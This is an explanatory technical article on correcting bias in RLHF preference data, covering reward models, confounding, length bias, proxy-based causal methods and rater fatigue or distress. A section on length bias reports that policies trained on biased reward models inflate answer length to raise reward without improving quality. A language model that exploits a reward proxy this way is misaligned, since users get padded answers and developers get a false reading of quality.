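# Debiasing human preference data with negative controls and proxy causal inference

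## Preference labels, reward models and hidden common causes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements of the models' answers. Raters read two responses to the same prompt and record which they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The method is popular because many qualities of a good answer, such as tone, are easier to recognise in a comparison than to write down as a rule.

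Raters' choices depend on more than the quality of the responses. Raters tend to favour longer answers, they get tired, and much of what influences them is not recorded in the data. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when people who take a drug differ in unmeasured ways from those who do not. Proximal causal inference is a set of statistical methods that correct for a hidden influence using two imperfect measurements of it, called proxies. Applying these methods to preference data still mostly means combining known components. No published study appears to have run the full two-proxy method on human preference labels and trained a reward model on the result.

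### From raters' choices to a trained model

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against that reward model.

Most large developers buy preference labels from vendors who manage the raters. A smaller contract might cost around $500,000 and run for six weeks, with a delivery each week. Raters often mark their preference on a scale, for example five points from "A much better" to "B much better", and developers commonly reduce the mark to a binary choice before training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, describes one of the better documented collections, with 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters.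 Three to five people independently judged each pair on a six-step scale. The team kept the three ratings that agreed best for each pair, discarded the pair if even those three differed widely, and otherwise averaged them.

Write x for the prompt, y and y' for the two responses, and L for the preference label, with L = 1 if the rater chose y. Nearly all reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response has an unobserved reward r and that only the gap between the two rewards matters:

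P(L = 1 | x, y, y') = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To fit r, developers minimise the average log-loss over the labels. With Δ for the gap r(x, y) − r(x, y'), the loss on one label is

−L log σ(Δ) − (1 − L) log σ(−Δ).

If the rater chose y, the loss is 0.13 when the model scores y 2 points above the other response and 2.13 when it scores y 2 points below. The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that returns a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that when this number is a linear function of fixed text features, fitting the reward model amounts to logistic regression on the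 difference between the two responses' features.

The language model in training, called the policy and written π, then has to earn a high reward without drifting too far from its starting point π_ref. The standard objective is the expected reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref. Its exact solution gives each response a probability proportional to

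π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ).

In practice, developers approximate this with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much the policy changes at each step. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the labels. Distorted labels still affect it, because it substitutes the formula above into the Bradley–Terry model and so depends on the same data in the same way.

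### Potential labels

A reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a causal question, with the comparison a rater sees as the treatment and the label as the outcome. For each rater they define a potential label L(x; y, y'), the choice the rater would make if shown responses y and y' to prompt x. Each rater has a potential label for every possible comparison, but the data contain only the labels for the few comparisons the rater saw. They want to estimate E[L(x; y, y')], the average potential label over the population of raters.

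Three conditions are enough to recover it:

- Consistency: the recorded label equals the potential label for the comparison that the rater saw.
- No hidden confounding: the potential labels are statistically independent of which comparison the rater saw. Raters who saw one kind of comparison must not differ systematically in their tastes from raters who saw another.
- Positivity: every comparison of interest has some chance of appearing.

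The argument takes two lines. Because of independence, the average potential label in the whole population equals the average among those raters who happened to see (x, y, y'). Because of consistency, that second average is just the share of them who chose y, and positivity guarantees that there are such raters to count. So E[L(x; y, y')] = P(L = 1 | x, y, y'), and if we call this share p, inverting the sigmoid gives

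r(x, y) − r(x, y') = log(p / (1 − p)).

Preference labels can identify only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Adding any amount c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves this difference unchanged, and therefore the preference probability and the loss as well. No number of labels can distinguish r from r + c(x), so the scores of answers to different prompts have no fixed relation to each other.

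When raters disagree, the fitted reward gap describes their pooled vote and may not match their average strength of preference. Suppose half of the raters choose y with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5. The overall share is 0.7, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85, but the average of the two groups' own gaps is 1.10.

Positivity cannot hold literally for text, since almost all possible responses are absent from any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited number of underlying features determine the reward, and require only that every combination of those features can occur. They also found that even near-violations can reduce a reward model's accuracy. In one experiment, they built labels from two scores, truthfulness and instruction-following, varied the correlation between the scores in the training data, and tested the reward models on pairs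 where the correlation was negative. Accuracy on those pairs fell from 64.5% with uncorrelated training scores to 57.8% at a correlation of 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed most of the drop.

### A hidden common cause

Ordinary data collection violates the condition of no hidden confounding more easily than the other two conditions. Hernán and Robins give an example in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024). People who carry a cigarette lighter develop lung cancer more often than people who do not, because smoking leads people to carry lighters and also causes the disease. An investigator who never asks about smoking will find a real association but wrongly conclude that lighters cause cancer. The association disappears among non-smokers.

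Preference data have the same structure whenever one unrecorded trait affects both the comparisons a rater sees and how the rater judges them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who write their own prompts. These experts ask about niche topics, which bring out technical answers, and they also like technical answers more than other people do.

Suppose half of all raters are experts, and for a niche type of prompt, 80% of experts and 40% of non-experts would choose a technical answer over a plain one. Across all raters, 60% would choose the technical answer. But if experts write 90% of these prompts, the share of recorded labels favouring the technical answer is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 76%. The fitted reward gap is then 1.15, whereas the population's preference corresponds to a gap of 0.41.

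Collecting more labels does not remove the bias. The standard error of the observed share falls from about 4 percentage points with 100 labels to about 0.4 with 10,000, but the estimate converges on 76% instead of 60%. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* defines systematic error as error that would remain in an infinitely large study. An analyst who knows who the experts are can correct the estimate by computing the share within each group, 80% and 40%, and weighting the groups by their true sizes, which gives 60%.

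### Noise, systematic distortion and confounding

Let U stand for the unrecorded trait or condition, and u for its possible values. The share of raters who choose y among those who saw a given comparison is

P(L = 1 | x, y, y') = Σ_u P(L = 1 | x, y, y', u) · P(u | x, y, y').

The first factor is how raters of type u judge the pair, and the second is how common that type is among the people who saw the pair.

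Random noise belongs to the first factor. The part due to chance in who voted which way shrinks as labels accumulate, but the effect of careless errors does not. If raters press the wrong button 10% of the time, a true preference of 80% shows up as 74%, and the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. The better response still ranks higher as long as the error rate is below one half. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, deliberately corrupted training labels and found that it took between one-sixth and one-third of them to halve the reward signal. The usual accuracy measure barely changed, so this kind of corruption is hard to notice. Asking the raters is not much of a safeguard either, because when Wu secretly swapped people's stated preferences, 91% of the swaps went undetected.

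Systematic distortion pushes judgements in a consistent direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through a case in which a fraction f of labels comes from raters in an altered state, such as sustained distress, that raises the probability of choosing response y by δ. The overall probability then rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted reward gap moves by about 0.12. Adding more raters who share the tendency does not remove this shift, even if they judge independently. Correlation between their judgements also reduces precision. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. These figures are illustrative. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to audit for it, but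 nobody has yet measured the size of the effect in real preference data.

Such a distortion can occur without confounding. If every rater is equally exhausted, whatever the comparison, the condition of no hidden confounding holds and the data correctly describe what exhausted raters prefer. But developers wanted the judgement of rested raters, which is a different target preference. Confounding arises from the second factor, when P(u | x, y, y') differs from P(u), as when experts made up 90% of those who saw the niche comparison but 50% of the population. Allocating comparisons to raters at random would make those two quantities equal and remove the confounding, but it would not remove the shared exhaustion.

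These problems can occur together in real datasets and be hard to separate. In the NVIDIA data, one vendor's raters handled general, scientific and coding prompts, and another vendor's handled the multilingual ones. The first group mostly gave clear preferences, while the second mostly rated the two responses as nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Since neither group judged the other's prompts, we cannot tell from the labels alone which explanation is right, even though the vendor is known for every pair.

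Kobalczyk and van der Schaar produced a similar failure deliberately. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has helpfulness labels for one set of prompts and harmlessness labels for another, and added synthetic labels for the missing combinations. All three reward models received the rater's objective as an input. When objective and prompt type matched perfectly in training, every model scored just under 55% on mismatched examples, not far above guessing. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched examples. Observing the common cause is therefore not enough without positivity.

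Usually, however, nobody observes this variable. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the preference datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the responses and the label. They often include a timestamp, but only sometimes a rater identifier. They mostly lack information on workload, breaks and earlier exposure to disturbing material, as well as logs of who received which task. At best, an analyst has a proxy, an observed but imperfect measurement of the hidden variable.

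Adjusting for a proxy as if it were the hidden variable itself can leave most of the bias in place. In the medical example, if the only information about expertise is a questionnaire that classifies 80% of people correctly, grouping raters by their questionnaire result and reweighting as before lowers the estimate only from 76% to 73%, when the truth is 60%. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues, 2020) treats this as the normal condition of research outside the laboratory, where measured background variables are at best proxies for the true confounders. It also shows, for a simple linear model, that adding a second proxy as another ordinary control variable generally leaves a bias. The paper's alternative is to give the two proxies different roles and use the relation between them. For preference data, the question is whether two imperfect measurements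 of a hidden influence on raters can substitute for observing it.

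## Length bias and what proxies could remove from it

Response length is probably the best documented influence on preference labels, but people use "length bias" for three different things. Raters may reward length for its own sake, choosing a padded answer over a shorter one with the same content. Longer answers may also be better on average, because a complete answer tends to need more words, so raters who choose them are judging quality. Finally, a reward model may give length more weight than the raters did. Developers want to remove the preference for length itself and the reward model's extra weight on it, but keep the preference for quality.

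### How much raters and reward models favour length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides much of the early evidence, using three datasets and 7-billion-parameter models. The longer response won 55.7% of the pairs in WebGPT, where people compared answers to questions. It won 59.6% in a Stack Exchange dataset, where upvotes determined the label, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of dialogues with synthetic labels. The reward models depended on length much more than these modest majorities suggest. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD.

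Policies trained on these rewards wrote longer responses. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward remained when the team compared responses of similar length from before and after training. When the team replaced the learned reward with a score based on length alone, the resulting WebGPT policy beat its starting point in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a policy trained on the ordinary reward model. AI systems judged these comparisons, and they may themselves favour longer responses.

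None of this shows why the longer answers won. To find out, an experimenter has to change an answer's length and keep everything else the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length and four other features: list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 queries and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate that feature. Because rewriting also changes other things about an answer, they then had the model rewrite the exaggerated version to undo the exaggeration, and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

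Preference models favoured the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, and they disagreed with the human majority in about 39%. The correlation between feature and preference, averaged over the five features, was −0.12 for the human labels and +0.36 for the labels of a strong reward model. For length alone, the correlations were −0.09 and +0.67. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people chose it 33.7%. With 100 pairs, the human figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so it is clearly below one half. However, this experiment tested redundant wording in answers to short English questions. Raters who dislike obvious padding might still be too generous to a long answer full of plausible detail.

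The data used to train these reward models do not obviously explain their behaviour. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the chosen response was longer in 44.6% of cases and shorter in 51.6%. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise found only a modest difference in length between chosen and rejected responses. Singhal and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They tracked their reward models' confidence on each training pair and found little confidence either way on most pairs. Where the models were confident, their predictions mostly followed length, including on pairs they confidently got wrong. A small number of easy examples may therefore teach a reward model to rely on length even when the dataset is nearly balanced.

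### Quality as the hidden variable

Length itself is not a hidden confounder, since anyone can count the words. The hidden variable is the quality gap between the two responses, which affects both the length gap and the label. With A for the length gap, U for the quality gap and L for the label, the causal diagram has three arrows:

U → A, U → L and A → L.

Quality here means the content an answer conveys, and length means the number of words it takes to convey it. The distinction matters because extra words often add information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the preferences of AI judges into "desirability", which covers correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which does. In the diagram, useful extra information is part of U, and the arrow from A to L represents only the effect of wordiness when the content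 is held fixed.

A linear version of the diagram shows the problem. Measure every variable from its average and write

L = τA + γU + noise,

where τ is the raters' habit of rewarding length and γ is their response to quality. Suppose that A = U + V, where V is wordiness unrelated to quality, and that U and V each have a variance of 1. An analyst who regresses the labels on length obtains the slope

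Cov(A, L) / Var(A) = τ + γ · Cov(A, U) / Var(A) = τ + γ/2.

If τ is 0.05 and γ is 0.20, the slope is 0.15, three times the raters' actual bonus for length. Subtracting 0.15A from the labels leaves −0.10A + 0.20U, so the "corrected" labels penalize length twice as much as the raters rewarded it. An answer that is one unit better, and therefore one unit longer, should gain 0.20 for its quality but gains only 0.10.

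Raters who dislike wordiness could have produced the same slope. If τ is −0.05 and γ is 0.40, the slope is again 0.15, so longer answers still win more often. Collecting more labels would not help determine which pair of values is right.

A reward model takes the whole response as input, but it learns what counts as quality only from the labels, which contain both terms. A model that fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce τA + γU, including the habit. A model that measures quality imperfectly can give length even more weight, because length then serves as a second clue to quality. Suppose the model has a noisy measurement W = U + error, with an error variance of 1. The best linear prediction of the label from A and W gives length a weight of τ + γ/3, or about 0.12 in the first example, when the true habit is 0.05. Exaggeration can arise this way, but this cannot fully explain it in the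 models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, since longer responses won slightly less than half of the training pairs in their sample.

Two proxies for quality could separate the terms. Let Z = U + error and W = U + error be two noisy measurements whose errors are unrelated to each other, to wordiness and to the noise in the label. Then two equations hold:

Cov(A, L) = τ · Var(A) + γ · Cov(A, W)

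Cov(Z, L) = τ · Cov(Z, A) + γ · Cov(Z, W).

An analyst can compute every variance and covariance from the data, because the error in W drops out of W's covariances with A and Z. In the first example, the equations become 0.30 = 2τ + γ and 0.25 = τ + γ, which give τ = 0.05 and γ = 0.20. In the second, where raters dislike wordiness, the left-hand sides are 0.30 and 0.35, so τ = −0.05 and γ = 0.40.

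The numbers are invented, and in practice it is hard to find measurements that respond to content but not to length. For some prompts, one proxy might be whether the final answer matches a reference solution, and the other an expert's grade for a summary of fixed length. A count of factual errors would be a poor choice, because a longer answer has more chances for error. A score from an AI judge may also depend on length. On one set of medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings.

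### Removing length directly

Most existing methods do not try to measure quality. The simplest one balances the data by discarding pairs until, for each size of length gap, the longer response wins as often as it loses. When Singhal and colleagues did this on WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy on held-out labels fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On the Stack Exchange data, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, yet a policy trained with the balanced reward model gave much shorter answers and beat the ordinary policy in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation between reward and length.

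We should expect even a perfect correction to lose some accuracy, because the held-out labels contain the same bias as the training labels. But balancing forces the whole slope, τ + γ/2 in the example, to zero, which is the right target only if quality and length are unrelated.

Regression on length makes the same assumption. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects a finished reward model. It estimates the typical score at each length with a locally weighted regression over a batch of scored responses, then subtracts that estimate from each response's score. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead corrects the model during training. One network learns a curved relation between length and reward, and the reward model then minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus the absolute correlation between its scores and that curve. The curve can capture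 a bias that levels off for very long answers, which a straight line would miss, but it does not help determine how much of the relation is due to quality. In the linear example, requiring zero correlation with length again produces −0.10A + 0.20U.

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) divide the hidden factors behind a response into those that depend on a recorded feature such as length and those that are independent of it, and train the reward model only on the independent factors. They prove that these factors can be recovered from the data, up to an invertible transformation, if the other factors vary enough with length. The theorem guarantees that the recovered factors are independent of length, but not that they capture all of quality. If thoroughness makes answers longer, the method discards thoroughness. A second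 theorem uses differences between raters when the unwanted feature hasn't been recorded. It requires that no irrelevant taste is common to all raters, because such a taste would be indistinguishable from quality.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tried a narrower intervention. Their method, CIRM, identifies neurons in a trained reward model whose activity correlates strongly with length or with one of four other surface features. When the model scores a response, CIRM replaces each of these neurons' activity with its median over a validation set. The aim is to recover the score difference that would remain if the two responses matched on these features. This works if the selected neurons carry information about length and not about quality. But if better answers are usually longer, neurons that track quality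 will also correlate with length, and the selection may include them.

The team used RM-Bench to compare CIRM with the regression method and with a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character, on two reward models, FsfairX and GRM. The better response is presented more elaborately than the worse one in RM-Bench's "Easy" pairs and less elaborately in its "Hard" pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the overall figure also includes an intermediate group.

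| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX | Regression on length | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM | Regression on length | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2 | 47.6 | 68.6 |

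Regression raised FsfairX's accuracy by 30 points on the Hard pairs and lowered it by 29 on the Easy ones. Overall accuracy did not change, so the average alone does not show this trade-off. CIRM avoided the trade-off mainly because it changed very little, altering fewer than 0.1% of FsfairX's neurons. On another benchmark, RewardBench, regression raised FsfairX's overall accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%, while CIRM raised it to only 86.8%. The measured benefit of a correction therefore depends heavily on how often the longer answer is the right one in the test.

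### Editing responses and prompts

If an edit changes an answer's length but not its quality, comparing the two versions isolates τ without a proxy, because the quality gap is zero by construction. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human votes in an experiment of this kind, and the results suggest that τ is negative for redundant padding.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, retrained a reward model using edited answers. They assumed that a response divides approximately into content and length, that a language model can edit either one while preserving the other, and that a preference between two responses of about the same length reflects the quality of their content. They started from 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer. GPT-4o-mini then produced about 474,000 comparisons with the content fixed and the length changed,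 and 471,000 with the length fixed and the content changed. A classifier checked whether the edits had preserved the meaning.

The team then looked for pairs where length seemed to decide the outcome. They dropped the original labels, ranked each pair with an existing reward model, and ranked it again with the edited versions. They flagged a pair if more than half of the edits reversed the ranking, which happened in 47% of cases. This figure measures how sensitive that reward model was to the edits on pairs selected because the longer response had won, so it does not estimate how often length swayed the raters.

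For each flagged pair, the retraining data include a comparison between the loser and a version of the winner cut to the same length, with the label reversed to favour the loser. They also include pairs in which a response beats a version of itself with the same length but worse content. The reversed labels are correct only if the shortening preserved everything of value. If the editor removed a useful detail, the reward model wrongly learns that the original content was worse.

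The results on reward-model tests are hard to interpret. On real user votes where the preferred response was much shorter, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. On the chat section of RewardBench, it fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. Guessing would score 50% on both, so the retrained model no longer relied on length but had not clearly learned another way to judge these pairs. The trained policy's results are better evidence. On AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark, its length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2% and its unadjusted win rate from 28.5% to 32.6%, while its responses became 45% shorter on average.

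Bharadwaj and colleagues used their edits more cautiously. They exaggerated a feature in the response that had already lost and trained the reward model to keep preferring the original winner. The label stays correct unless the exaggeration makes the losing response better than the winner. When they treated length, jargon and vagueness together, the reward models favoured the longer version in 45.2% of cases, down from 60.1% but still above the 33.7% for people. Accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%. When they treated features separately, though, disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so there was no excess preference to remove.

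It is also possible to leave the response alone and edit the prompt. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, add a length requirement to a prompt x, producing a second prompt x', and ask which of the two prompts the same response y fits better:

P(x preferred to x' | y) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x', y)).

A response that breaks the added requirement should score higher under the original prompt, and one that meets it should score higher under the new prompt. Because the response is identical under both prompts, neither its length nor its general quality can explain the difference in score. These comparisons also connect the scores of different prompts, which ordinary preference labels do not. The method assumes that the added requirement changes nothing else about what makes a good answer. Cai and colleagues report better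 reward models than those from ODIN, which has separate outputs for length and quality, as well as shorter and better responses from the trained policies. But they also train on the original pairs, which still contain whatever habit the raters had. The model learns from the added comparisons to treat length as something a user can ask for, but the comparisons do not measure τ.

### When length is wanted

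Users sometimes need a longer answer. Someone who asks for a full derivation or a detailed travel plan has good reason to mark down a brief reply, so a preference for length is then part of the target preference. The effect of length therefore varies with the prompt, and a correction that sets it to zero everywhere removes legitimate preferences along with the bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that, on prompts where raters favoured the longer response, both length balancing and separate outputs for length and quality more than doubled the reward model's failure rate. It also argues that correcting one bias can push a policy towards another.

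Tests of length correction can miss this damage. *BiasReducer* (2026), which proposes a correction that adapts to each case, includes a test set of real votes in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted response. In Kim and colleagues' evaluation, users also voted for the shorter response in every pair, so a reward model that always chose the shorter response would get a perfect score. Such tests need a counterpart in which the longer response is better.

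Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided the problem by testing on school mathematics, where they could check whether an answer was right. For each question, they compared a wrong answer with a concise correct one and with a wordy correct one. The wordy answers averaged 477 words, and the other two kinds averaged between 170 and 185. The test required a reward model to choose the correct answer equally often whether it was concise or wordy, but not to ignore length in general.

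All five reward models failed this test to some degree. An older model based on DeBERTa performed at chance when the answers were similar in length but picked the correct answer much more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to discourage a preference for length, picked the correct answer less often when it was wordy. A further length penalty would make these newer models' error worse.

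For their own correction, Fein and colleagues average the reward model's internal representations of wordy correct answers and of concise correct answers, take the difference between the two averages, and remove the component along that difference from every representation before the model computes a score. On RewardBench 2, this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older model but raised it from 0.27 to 0.31 for one of the newer ones. Accuracy across the five models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. On new mathematics questions, where each reward model chose the best of 64 attempts, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

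This design requires holding a large part of quality fixed. Most open-ended prompts offer no way to do that, so two imperfect measurements of quality would be most useful there. Even then, the proxies could only estimate how strongly length affects raters' preferences at a given quality. Developers would still have to decide how much of that effect to keep for each kind of prompt.

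## Rater fatigue and other hidden rater states

Labels depend on the rater as well as on properties of the responses, such as length and quality. People get tired, bored or upset over a working day, and may judge the same pair differently in the morning and in the evening. This changing condition is called the rater state. The harm it does to the data depends on how strongly it affects raters' choices and on whether raters in different states see different comparisons.

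### Measured signs of fatigue

Most of the evidence comes from people who label single texts. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. After a training round, the students labeled seven batches of 500 tweets, and the software recorded the time of every label. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. More than half of the fall came between the fourth and fifth batches.

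The students also gave longer runs of identical labels as the work went on, most consistently in two of the three cases. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, which the team interprets as labelling on "autopilot". But a change in the mix of tweets could produce much of the increase, because runs also get longer when one or two labels become more common. Randomly ordered labels in the proportions of the finished dataset would give an average run of about 1.6, and only two labels, used equally often, would give 2.

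Speed did not predict agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the largest drop came early, while agreement was still high. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on the others. Response time is easy to record, but as a proxy for fatigue it may measure practice as much as tiredness. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people chose which of two posts a moderator should review first, and their average time fell from 31.7 seconds on the first pair to 13.2 on the fifteenth.

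The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students worked. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. But the average gap was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the last, and some of the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines. The effect of the gap is therefore confounded with the effects of tiredness and pressure. High agreement also does not show that the labels were right. The team suggests that people who label at the same moment have similar energy levels and read borderline cases in similar ways. If so, they may also make the same mistakes.

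Experiments on task order give firmer evidence that conditions change labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they marked tweets as hate speech or offensive language. In two versions, people labeled up to 50 tweets for one category and then the same tweets for the other. They marked 59.0% as offensive when that category came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. Kern and colleagues mention fatigue in the second block as a possible reason why models predicted some of these labels less well, but by then people had also just labeled every tweet for the other category. Order can also matter without fatigue. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported that several highly subjective texts in a row made the next ones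 seem more objective.

Very little of this research concerns preference ranking. One exception is Du (2025), *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, which reports that the quality of side-by-side preference labels fell by 0.08 per hour with a binary choice, 0.06 with a five-point scale and 0.03 with the sliders that Du proposes. Each group had only five raters, and Du does not define the quality measure, so we cannot convert these figures into an effect on preferences. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found no clear fatigue effect. Judges chose between two documents, and their accuracy stayed about the same across the early, middle and late thirds of their choices. However, they were looking for signs of AI-assisted writing rather than choosing the document they preferred.

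Repeated judgements show that individual raters are inconsistent, but usually not why. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same response pairs again after three days. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the team tested models only on pairs that people had marked "much better". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI responses out of 100. When the same person scored two near-identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person scored the same greeting and reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Most widely used preference datasets contain no such repeats, so they can't be checked this way.

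Inconsistency biases an average only if the changes tend to go in one direction. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the study does not establish that raters tend to drift in the same direction. Neither the time of day nor the idea's position in the survey predicted its rating, but each survey contained only seven ideas, so people had little opportunity to tire.

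### Distress as a source of shared bias

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that raters' judgements might be correlated because sustained distress makes raters favour responses that acknowledge emotion immediately, offer unconditional validation and delay practical advice. The distress might carry over from other work, such as labelling violent material for safety systems, or come from preference prompts that describe abuse or self-harm. If it carries over, a rater's choices should depend on earlier assignments. If the prompts cause it, choices should drift within a session as the share of distressing prompts rises.

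Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Public sources rarely show whether the same people also rank responses, and there is little direct evidence about preference raters.

If a fraction f of labels comes from raters whose state changes their probability of choosing y by δ, the average probability of choosing y changes by fδ. A 3-point shift from an even split moves the fitted reward gap by about 0.12. The same shift has a larger effect when most raters agree, so a fall from 90% to 87% choosing y shrinks the gap by 0.30.

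The direction of δ matters more than whether raters are tired. If exhausted raters just pick the response on the left, randomising the positions turns their habit into noise, which pulls every pair towards an even split. But if they come to prefer short or soothing answers, randomising the positions doesn't remove that preference. It favours the same kind of response across many pairs, so a reward model can learn it.

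Correlation between raters does not change the expected shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure. In groups of n raters with a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective sample size is the number of raters divided by

1 + (n − 1)ρ.

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and an assumed correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard error of an even split is 7.2 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if the raters were independent. A 3-point shift is then less than half a standard error rather than nearly two.

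Comparing raters with each other would not reveal a shift they share. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes two reviewers who scored the same AI agent, one scoring 0.79 standard deviations lower than the other on the same batches. Overlapping assignments made that difference visible. If both reviewers had become stricter at the same rate, the scores would have looked as if the agent had got worse. Detecting a shared shift requires an item with a known answer, such as a catch question.

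A direct test of the distress hypothesis would track raters' choices as their exposure to distressing material accumulates, which requires data that only developers and vendors hold. Outsiders could instead audit finished models. The audit uses 200 prompts in four categories, two about trauma or loneliness and one neutral, and measures features such as how early a response offers validation. If the hypothesis is right, these features should be concentrated in the answers to distressing prompts. The proposed pilot compares three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. It would show whether the measurements work, but could not trace a pattern to distressed people, partly because a model, GPT-4o, rated the new comparisons used in preference tuning.

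### Random assignment and routing

Whether a rater state such as fatigue confounds preference data depends on how the platform assigns comparisons to raters. Suppose rested raters choose a careful answer over a merely fluent one 80% of the time, tired raters do so 60% of the time, and half of all labels come from tired raters. If the platform assigns pairs at random, tired raters supply half the labels on every pair, and the careful answer wins 70% of the votes. This is an unconfounded estimate of how this workforce judges, although rested raters alone would have favored the careful answer 80% of the time.

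Now suppose the platform leaves difficult prompts until the end of a shift, so that tired raters supply 80% of the labels on difficult prompts and 20% of those on easy ones. The careful answer now wins 64% of votes on difficult prompts and 76% on easy ones, even though raters in any given state judge both kinds identically. A reward model would learn a gap of 0.58 for the difficult prompts and 1.15 for the easy ones, and so would wrongly give care less weight when the question is hard.

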